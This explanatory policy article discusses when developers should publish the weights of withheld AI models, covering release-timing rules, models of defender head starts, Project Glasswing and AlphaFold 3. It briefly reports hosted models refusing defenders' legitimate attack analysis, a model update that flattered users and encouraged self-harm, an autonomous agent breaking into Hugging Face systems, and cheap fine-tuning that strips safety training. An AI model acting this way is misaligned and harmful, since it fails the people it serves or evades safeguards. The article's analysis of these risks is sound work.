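# When to open the weights of a withheld AI model: fixed delays, successor triggers and evidence-based triggers

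## Why a developer would open a model late, and the four rules for when

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the trained model's file has the model. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. Some developers launch a new model as a service and say they will publish the weights later. They then have to decide when, and four rules for doing so are in circulation.

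A model has open weights when its developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models open source, but that usually overstates their openness because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out, most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training pipeline. A withheld model is one whose developer has not published the weights, even if millions of people use it every day through a website. Such use, through the developer's own servers, is called hosted deployment. A model's release lag is the time between its first hosted availability and the publication of its weights.

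### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its model can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and quickly replace the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show why this control matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI has also released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy but could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

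Filters don't help once the weights are public, since whoever runs the model can switch them off. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples) for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, so hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its protections will hold either, but the developer can at least shut that service down.

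Hardware does slow people down. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek's V3 model locally cost about $256,000, not including servers, though renting is often easier. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. However, once one of those actors has removed a model's safeguards, others can download the altered copy without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

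A developer can open a withheld model at any time, but it also can't reverse the release, because other people will already have copies. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) described this as the lack of an "undo" function. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses nearly the same phrase and adds that licences are a weak substitute, since Meta's terms prohibited military use and users allegedly put its models to Chinese military purposes anyway.

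Publishing a model's weights too early is a worse mistake than publishing them too late, because a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot take back published weights. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, but it doesn't help a developer choose how long to wait, since it is as true in the tenth year as in the first week. Waiting also has drawbacks, because some research into how models work inside requires the weights, and organisations whose data may not leave the premises need a model they can run on site. A rule for when to release the weights therefore has to depend on something about the risk that changes with time.

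### Marginal risk, and why the date matters

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The idea as applied to open models comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which compares the intentional misuse that open models make possible with what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which expert delegations from 30 countries contributed, recorded a "high-level consensus" that this was the right way to judge openness. Marginal risk can be written as the expected harm if the weights are public from a given date, minus the expected harm if they are not.

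Suppose a developer has a model that finds a class of software flaw that no public tool can find. Publishing the weights today would give that ability to every attacker with enough hardware. Publishing the same weights in a year, once three other open models can do the same, would give attackers almost nothing new, because they could already use those models.

Baselines do tend to move in this direction. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* estimates that training GPT-3, the most powerful model of its kind in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. By September 2022, an equally powerful model was in theory available for $450,000. Defences also improve as software makers fix flaws and institutions learn to expect scams. Both kinds of change can lower the marginal risk of releasing a withheld model, even if its weights stay the same.

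A substitute is another model or route that gives an actor the same capability without the withheld weights, so whether a substitute is "equivalent" depends on the actor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a formal model in which withholding delays only the actors who have no other route to a comparable capability. A state laboratory, for example, may have a route that a lone amateur lacks. Closed models complicate the comparison further, because a hosted competitor that can perform a dangerous task but reliably refuses to is not a substitute for most attackers, whatever its benchmark score.

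In 2025 Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, flagged its then newest model, Opus 4, as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which, Özcan and colleagues report, outscored Opus 4 on aggregate capability benchmarks. If R1 was equally dangerous, keeping Opus 4 closed did very little to reduce the risk. But Özcan and colleagues also note that those benchmarks do not correspond to the undisclosed measures Anthropic used, so R1's higher scores do not show that it was as capable of helping with such weapons. Evidence on the harms themselves was also thin. People had agreed that marginal risk was the quantity to measure, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* surveyed seven commonly described routes to misuse and found that past studies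 did not clearly assess it for most of them.

### Three reasons to wait

The plainest reason to delay is money. A developer that has paid for a training run wants to earn it back, and once the weights are public, any company with the hardware can serve the same model if the licence permits. Özcan and colleagues list competitive advantage among the legitimate reasons developers may have for withholding parts of a model. This kind of delay is unrelated to safety and is no longer needed once the model stops earning money, often because a better one has replaced it.

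A developer may also want to give defenders a head start, because a model that finds holes in software helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break in. During a defender window, selected defenders can use the model to find and repair holes before its weights are public. How long the window should last depends on how fast they can patch, which may take weeks for a browser and years for a factory's control system. But defenders the developer did not select must wait until the window ends to adapt the model and run it on their own infrastructure, which Tse and colleagues count as a benefit of open weights for vulnerability research and incident response.

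A developer may also wait in order to learn. Testing before launch misses things, and a large hosted deployment reveals uses that testers didn't think of. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend widening access gradually, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plan while it still can. This kind of delay is useful only while people are using the model, and it should end when the developer has learned enough.

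A developer can have all of these motives at once, and outsiders can't tell them apart while the weights are withheld, but the motives can require different release rules. Suppose a developer promises to release each model's weights when the next model ships, and the next one ships after ten weeks. The developer's revenue is safe because customers have moved on, but hospitals and utilities that were halfway through patching are now exposed. If the developer instead waits until defenders report that they have finished, that may happen while the model is still its main product, which gives it a strong reason to conclude that they need more time. Publishing an older model can also endanger the newer one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, and models released a few months apart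 by the same developer are among the most similar.

### The four rules

Under a calendar rule, the developer opens the withheld model's weights after a fixed period. Under a successor rule, it opens them once a stronger model has replaced the withheld one. Under a catch-up rule, it opens them once open models can do what the withheld one can. Under a clean-record rule, it opens them once hosted use has gone on long enough without serious misuse.

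| Rule | What starts the clock | What ends it | Who observes the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | First hosted availability | The set period runs out | Anyone who knows the launch date |
| Successor | First hosted availability | The developer releases a stronger model | Anyone can see the launch; someone must judge "stronger" |
| Catch-up | First hosted availability, though elapsed time plays no part | Open models match this one on agreed tests | Anyone who can test both |
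| Clean-record | Start of monitored hosted use | Enough use without serious misuse | The developer, who has the logs, and any auditor it admits |

The successor rule closely fits the revenue motive, and the clean-record rule puts the learning motive into practice. A calendar rule can serve defenders if someone can estimate roughly how long they need. The catch-up rule differs from the other three because it tracks the baseline risk that is subtracted to calculate marginal risk, and has little to do with earnings, patches or the model's own record.

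Anthony Barrett proposed the clean-record rule in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, which quotes the passage in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. He recommended that developers who plan to publish weights first offer secured access, and hold the weights until "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period". The rule's effect depends almost entirely on how long that period is, which the passage doesn't specify.

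NTIA classes this proposal as "staged release", a phrase whose meaning has shifted. In 2019 OpenAI used it for publishing the weights of ever larger versions of its GPT-2 language model, with time between stages to notice problems with the smaller versions. According to the forum post *Staged release*, as developers came to offer most of their leading models only through a service, the phrase came to mean, loosely, letting a few people use a model before letting many. NTIA uses this newer sense, defining staged release as progressively wider access as the developer evaluates the effects. The GPT-2 release ended with the largest model's weights in public. A staged release in the newer sense may end the same way, or it may end with a service open to all and the weights still on the developer's servers, so a company that promises one has not necessarily promised to open the weights.

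### How things stood in December 2026

Strong open models were plentiful by then, though most of the very best models were closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced open models trailed the closed frontier "by only several months". Companies disagreed about whether this was good. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring openness. It also notes that NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and that the government should build the capacity to monitor and to act later.

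Nobody had settled when a developer should open a model. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in July 2025. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to manage the risks, and no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Nor had a period of limited access become an established habit, to judge by what developers wrote about their own releases. Casper and colleagues took ten organisations whose 2025 models people downloaded most, read the documentation of each one's most popular model, and found no mention of staged deployment in any of it. (They add that a developer may have done it without saying so.)

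One large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for open weights, has put its conditions in writing. On December 3, 2026, it posted a risk policy that sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes. DeepSeek may publish a model that falls below the strongest existing open models once it passes the applicable safety assessment. A model that matches or beats the strongest open ones, but is not at the frontier, needs further risk analysis, mitigation and the approval of an internal ethics committee. For a model at the frontier, DeepSeek must also show, in internal written records, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek assigns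 the tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and that it tests candidates for open release without the filters of its hosted service.

Because the tiers are relative, a model that DeepSeek held back would move to lower tiers as other companies' open models improved, even if the model itself didn't change. This is nearly a catch-up rule, except that reaching the lowest tier permits DeepSeek to publish the model but doesn't require it to. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha based on copies that users had saved.

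## What a delay achieves: who is held back, and for how long

All four rules make people wait for the weights, which is useful only if the wait holds attackers back more than it does defenders. It may not, because a state agency that wants a withheld model can try to steal it, train its own or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't do any of these. Commey's model starts from this difference. In it, every group eventually gets an equivalent capability, and much depends on who gets it first.

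### Who waits

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute whenever a developer withholds the weights. Opportunistic adversaries mostly misuse what is cheap and public, so there are more of them when access is easy. Defenders, a scattered population of software maintainers, companies and institutions, also look for substitutes, often with less money.

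The developer chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, the model stays behind a service or some other gate. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone gets the weights after τ (tau) years. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights on the first day, either with default safeguards or with almost none. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still prevent much of the opportunistic misuse (62% in the baseline) and slightly hinder legitimate work.

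Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a random time and at a constant rate, so its chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. A rate of λ (lambda) per year means an average wait of 1/λ years. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of a little over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. With these rates, withholding the weights delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries.

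After one year, 61% of such adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute anyway. Publishing the model at the start therefore helps the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who would still lack one, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain more. Adversaries gain more if defenders are the faster group. In one of Commey's examples, where adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In either case, opportunists gain nearly the whole capability, because they have hardly any other way to get it. A developer could therefore have a good reason to withhold a model even if doing so barely slows a foreign intelligence agency.

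### The chance that a defender window works

Selected defenders become safer only after they have used the model to find flaws, written the patches and installed them. Commey models a defender window as successful if the defenders finish this work before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before its weights become public.

Call the rate at which defenders finish μ (mu), and take any moment t inside the window. The chance that the defenders finish in a tiny interval dt just after t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at t is e^(−λt). Commey treats the two times as independent, so the chance of both is the product, μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt. Adding up these products from the start of the window to its end at τ gives

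P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. The table gives the formula's results for that value and two kinds of adversary, one with the baseline rate and one that needs four months on average.

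| Length of window | Adversaries need about a year (λ = 0.95) | Adversaries need four months (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 9% |
| Three months | 42% | 34% |
| Six months | 60% | 43% |
| One year | 70% | 45% |
| No end | 72% | 45% |

How fast adversaries work hardly matters if the delay is two weeks, because defenders have barely started by then, but it matters a great deal if the delay is a year. Extending the delay beyond a year does almost nothing, because either the adversaries or the defenders have nearly always finished by then.

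Doubling the defenders' speed always helps more than doubling the window, because a longer window also gives the adversaries more time. Starting from a six-month window with λ = 0.95, extending the window to a year raises the chance from 60% to 70%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 80%. Against the faster adversaries the difference is larger (45% for the longer window, 61% for the faster defenders). If defenders are slow, even a long window can achieve very little. In Commey's example of μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a year-long window yields 11%, and no window, however long, can do better than one in nine.

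Commey chose all of these rates as illustrations, not from data, and notes that nobody has measured how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute. The formula also assumes that a substitute either fully replaces the withheld model or doesn't replace it at all, although a model could match the withheld one at finding flaws and be much worse at carrying out an intrusion. It describes one representative defender, whose patches all work, and leaves out the possibility that a selected recipient leaks the model.

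### Which policy comes out best

A window can succeed and still be the wrong choice, because the people outside it lose the use of the model in the meantime. Commey therefore scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, discounted over time, and subtracts a one-off penalty because nobody can recall published weights. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, very closely followed by immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and release with almost no safeguards −1.955. The search for the best window stopped at two years, and Commey warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation.

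To test how much the ranking depends on the baseline, Commey recalculated it at 2,048 points spread evenly over plausible ranges for thirteen of the inputs. Release with safeguards ranked first at 43.6% of the points, a defender-first window at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3%, and release with almost no safeguards at 6.8%. These shares count points within ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. They change with the ranges. Controlled access ranks first at 7.7% of the points when the ranges are narrower and at 32.3% when they are wider, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. The defender-first window ranks first at 642 of the original 2,048 points, but at 118 of those it leads by less than 0.01, compared with a typical gap of 0.227 between first and second place.

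The calculation is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Controlled access wins at 25.3% of the points in the slowest quarter of the range for how fast adversary states find substitutes, and at 12.9% in the fastest quarter. For opportunistic misuse, the share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range to 38.2% in the highest. Controlled access wins at 31.5% of the points when the assumed benefits of openness are small and at 6.5% when they are large. Two people could agree on how fast states find substitutes and still disagree about whether to publish the weights, because one of them expects far more opportunistic misuse by amateurs.

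### Deadlines that make defenders hurry

The problem of choosing a delay is older than large AI models. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) studied how long to keep a newly found software flaw secret while the vendor writes a patch. The best deadline in their model lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, giving the vendor enough time to write the patch and a reason to work on it promptly. The software industry settled on a deadline of about 90 days.

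Commey's defender window has the same structure, except that the threat is an adversary finding a substitute rather than an attacker rediscovering the flaw. However, the deadline in Commey's model does not affect anyone's effort. The defenders' rate stays at 2.5 whether they have two weeks or two years. If real defenders behave more like the vendors that Arora and colleagues describe, a generous or open-ended window would slow them down, and the arithmetic above suggests that the slowdown could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

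### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI system that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The lab first sets the number of seven-day rounds during which only the defender will have the new system. The defender and an attacker then race on up to three flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine more rounds for every user to install it. The attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing a shipped patch with the old software to see what the patch fixed.

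Each step has some chance of success per round, which depends on the player's AI model. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of these chances, so they gave benchmark results to a panel of five simulated security experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and used the panel's estimates. The newest model on the panel's list was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Under these estimates, when both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven rounds on average to get a working exploit, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve rounds and the defender usually ships first.

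This is why giving everybody a better model at the same time helps the defender so little. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's score improves only from −13.79 to −13.22. Keeping the attacker one generation behind raises the score to −9.47. For Mythos Preview, the lab's best window is 24 rounds (about 168 days) with two flaws and half that with one. Landolt and colleagues redrew the success rates at random to reflect the panel's disagreements, and some window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

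The 168-day figure deserves less confidence than the finding that a window helps. It depends on how much the lab loses from each round of delay, and Landolt and colleagues chose that value themselves, from the range in which an intermediate window is worth having. A more serious problem is that the attacker in their game gets the new capability only when the lab publishes it, and no rival lab ever releases something similar. In Commey's terms, the game sets λ to zero, although λ was clearly not zero in 2026.

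### Project Glasswing, April to August 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. It gave roughly 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison, 2026).

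Anthropic had not promised to open the weights. It planned a general hosted release once it had built stronger safeguards. The defenders' head start would therefore last until another developer released a comparable model that attackers could use, and Anthropic could not control when that happened.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of May 22, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Repairs went much more slowly in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send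 its reports more slowly.

That count was taken before most of the usual 90 days had passed, and Anthropic suspected that it missed some unannounced patches. But 75 is only about 2% of the nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic expected the scan to yield. Companies repairing their own code did far better. They patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a security tool built on Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. So no single value of μ in Commey's formula fits every case. A window that is long enough for a company with its own engineers may be far too short for a project run by volunteers. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme on June 2 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and they had two months less than the first group.

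At the launch, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But on a combined score for cyber tests, the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most attackers still had no substitute for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI put strict guardrails on the versions of GPT-5.5 it sold to the public.

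Open models took longer to catch up. The strongest one in June was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Attackers who relied on open weights were then still one generation behind, as in the game that Landolt and colleagues describe. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held the weights for two weeks before publishing them, a delay that Axios reported at the time in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a test in which the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers conceded that the head start was over, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and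 colleagues, 2026) that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived".

The head start over users of open models had lasted about twenty weeks. That is shorter than the low end of Anthropic's estimate, but within the four-to-seven-month lag given in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. The 168-day window would have run until September 22, more than three weeks after the substitute became available.

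These dates also show where Commey's constant rates go wrong. With μ = 2.5, a six-month window and adversaries who need twenty weeks on average, the formula gives the defenders a 45% chance. But it allows for some adversaries succeeding as early as the second week, while attackers who depend on open weights have nothing until a rival publishes a model, and then they all get it on the same day. If a substitute is certain to appear in exactly week twenty, the defenders' chance rises to 62%. Commey acknowledges that the mathematical model rules out common shocks of this kind. Constant rates are a better fit for a state that steals weights or trains its own model, so 45% may be the better estimate for the most dangerous adversaries.

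### The case against waiting

By June some 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but other defenders did not. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as the answer. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wants advanced defensive tools to be open to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not only to those chosen by a few closed-model companies. One reply is that Anthropic chose partners whose software billions of people use, so a repair by Apple or the Linux Foundation protects many who never touch the model. But those repairs don't fix the code that a hospital or a small firm wrote for itself, and the volunteers with too many bug reports needed time and money more than another model to find flaws.

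Hosted models can also refuse to help defenders who are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's response team asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team instead completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, working through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey, who recounts the episode, notes that there was no controlled comparison and that nobody knows how often such refusals happen. Some remedies don't require publishing the weights, such as an emergency mode for identified responders or a vetted copy of the model that a critical operator keeps on its own systems.

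The broader objection concerns research and competition. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that if open models always trail, every business, researcher and public agency will have to rent its best AI from a few firms. To show how much adaptation open weights allow, it notes that developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. It argues for openness by default, with restrictions only where solid evidence shows a risk that less burdensome measures can't deal with.

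Part of that argument is out of date. In August 2025 the commentary could say that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but eight months later Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in every major operating system, which is hard to call speculative. But the harm from opening such a model has so far been hard to see. Blanco reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that as of October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence, because victims often don't know which model an attacker used and a month is a short time.

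The objection about competition also concerns the length of the delay. Researchers lose some work if they get the weights six months late, but they depend on the developer permanently if they never get them. These harms keep growing for as long as the developer withholds the model, while the protection levels off. Against adversaries who need four months, the second half of a year-long window adds less than three percentage points to the defenders' chance of success. Once an adversary has a substitute, withholding the model no longer denies it that capability, though it can still deprive defenders of a useful tool and opportunists of an easy one.

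A developer may prefer to keep withholding the weights whether or not this improves security, because hosted access earns money either way. Commey points out that without records of what the selected defenders deployed, outsiders can't tell a real head start from privileged access that protected nobody. Commey proposes tying the delay to tested patches and protected systems, and reopening the decision whenever a new foreign model appears, the cost of running models falls sharply, or promised repairs don't arrive.

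## Fixed delays: opening after a set period

Tying a delay to finished patches, as Commey proposes, means collecting reports from hundreds of defenders and deciding which to believe. A calendar rule needs only a starting date and a number of days. The developer still has to decide which event starts the delay, how long it lasts, which files to release under which licence, and what may stop the release. The licence mattered as much as the date when Google DeepMind made such a promise in 2024.

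### AlphaFold 3, May to November 2024

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, such as drugs. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent. In May 2024 the journal *Nature* published the paper describing the model without its code, and researchers protested in an open letter that had more than 1,000 signatures by May 28. *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a report in the biotechnology magazine GEN, quotes Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg and DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli as replying that the team was "working on releasing the AF3 model (incl weights) for academic use" within six months. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of American biochemists, objected that the promise, made in a post on X, was not binding, that its details were vague and that its deadline was far away.

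The companies delivered on time. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) was updated on November 11, 2024, to announce the release of the code and weights for academic use. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the terms allow only non-commercial use, by or on behalf of non-commercial organisations, so a drug company can't use them for its own research. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, wrote that researchers had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval to get the weights. This access is narrower than "open weights" usually implies, but Jaderberg and Kohli had not promised more.

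The six-month delay had no obvious safety benefit. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risk. The delay may have briefly protected a commercial lead, but several companies had already developed open-source tools based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of *Nature*'s news report.

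### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer promises to publish a model's weights "after six months". It finishes training the model on January 1, lets its own staff use it from February 1, gives selected customers a preview on April 1 and launches it to the public on July 1.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Weights due |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | January 1 | July 1 |
| First internal use | February 1 | August 1 |
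| Limited preview | April 1 | October 1 |
| Public launch | July 1 | January 1 of the next year |

If the clock starts at the end of training, the weights are due on the day the public first gets the model, so there is no period of wide hosted use beforehand. A developer that wants to publish soon can therefore choose an early starting event, while a reluctant developer can choose a late one and then postpone it. Claude Mythos Preview was still a preview in June 2026, so a clock that starts at public launch would not have started by then.

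Long internal use has the same effect and is harder to spot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates each capability level by the first publicly available model to reach it, and warns that labs may have reached it earlier with private models. Outsiders don't see when training ends or when employees start using a model, so first access by anyone outside the company is about the earliest event they could check. That starting point also suits a delay meant to give defenders time, since they can't begin work until they have the model. If the developer is waiting to learn about misuse, public launch is a better starting point, because fifty carefully chosen customers will reveal little about what millions of users would try.

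Hosted models also change without changing their names, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. A developer could treat each update as a new model with its own delay, or restart a single delay at every update and never open the weights. A milder version of this problem occurs in the software licence of Materialize, a database project, where a bot moves the opening date forward every day so that it is always four years away. A copy from any given day can keep the date it came with, but someone who looked only at the current licence would never see the date get closer.

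### What software companies do with dates

Materialize uses the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB wrote. Anyone can read and modify the code from the start, but by default nobody may use it in production without separate permission. The licence names a Change Date, on which an ordinary open-source licence takes over. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a study for the Open Source Initiative, lists sixteen well-known projects that use the licence. Nine wait about four years, four wait three years, two wait about five, and one waits two.

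Companies mostly choose such delays to protect revenue, often by stopping rivals from selling the same software as a service. Schoen and colleagues suspect that the benefits of openness shrink as the delay grows. They also see some evidence that delays work best commercially for software that changes quickly. If a year-old version is good enough, customers have little reason to pay for the newest one.

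An early example is Ghostscript, from the 1990s, whose makers opened each version after about a year. They dropped the delay in 2006 because it made little difference to what companies paid them. Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors, shortened its delay from three years to two in 2023. The same year, HashiCorp put its previously open Terraform software under a four-year delay. Opponents accused the company of a bait-and-switch and started a rival version from the last open code.

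AI models improve quickly, so even a short delay should protect much of the revenue from a leading model. After a four-year delay, most users would no longer want the weights. But some customers don't need the latest model. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that the open model Meta released in October 2026 will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs for its closed model. A developer with that worry has a commercial reason to prefer a long delay, however risky the model is.

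A dated software licence is more dependable than a dated promise to release weights because it takes effect automatically. Users of Business Source software already have the code, and the licence changes on the Change Date even if the company has gone bankrupt or regrets the arrangement. Withheld weights stay on the developer's servers until someone uploads them. Schoen and colleagues note that stated intentions to open software are not always carried out.

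A developer can back its promise to open the weights on a set date by giving someone else the right to publish them. The developers of KDE, a free desktop environment, depended on a commercial toolkit called Qt, and a KDE foundation signed a series of contracts with Qt's owners. The owners had to release each version under an open licence within 12 months of any proprietary release. If they largely stopped developing Qt for more than a year, the foundation could publish it under a permissive licence itself, though it never had to. An AI developer could similarly deposit a copy of the weights with a third party that has instructions to publish them on the date. That would make the promise much more credible, but it would also create a second copy that could be stolen.

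### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has followed a public disclosure deadline for over a decade. It reports each flaw privately to the vendor and publishes the details after 90 days, or 30 days after the fix if the vendor ships one within that time. Google (2015) called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" choice; another programme allowed 120.

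Before adopting the 90-day deadline, Google's researchers let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, when it last updated the page, the team had tracked 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Project Zero's Ryan Schoen (2022) reports that the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years, and that vendors missed only one deadline in 2021.

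The comparison with the earlier period is better evidence for deadlines than the fall from 80 days to 52. The limit was 90 days throughout those three years, so something else must have contributed to the fall. Ryan Schoen suggests that vendors learned from one another, and cautions that the samples are small and that the team's choice of targets changed. Vendors may also handle Project Zero's reports faster than others because they know the team will publish. Still, the change was large: vendors went from taking over six months to fix bugs, or never fixing them, to nearly always fixing them within 104 days.

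A fixed date for publishing weights might hurry defenders, as Project Zero's disclosure deadlines hurry software vendors. But those deadlines mostly bind other companies, and Project Zero loses nothing by enforcing them, whereas an AI developer sets its own deadline, bears the losses from keeping it and can change it.

Enforcing the date is also more dangerous for weights than for software flaws. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because one flaw is usually just part of a working attack, and attackers who can build the rest could find other flaws. Releasing the weights of a model that finds flaws and writes exploits would help attackers far more.

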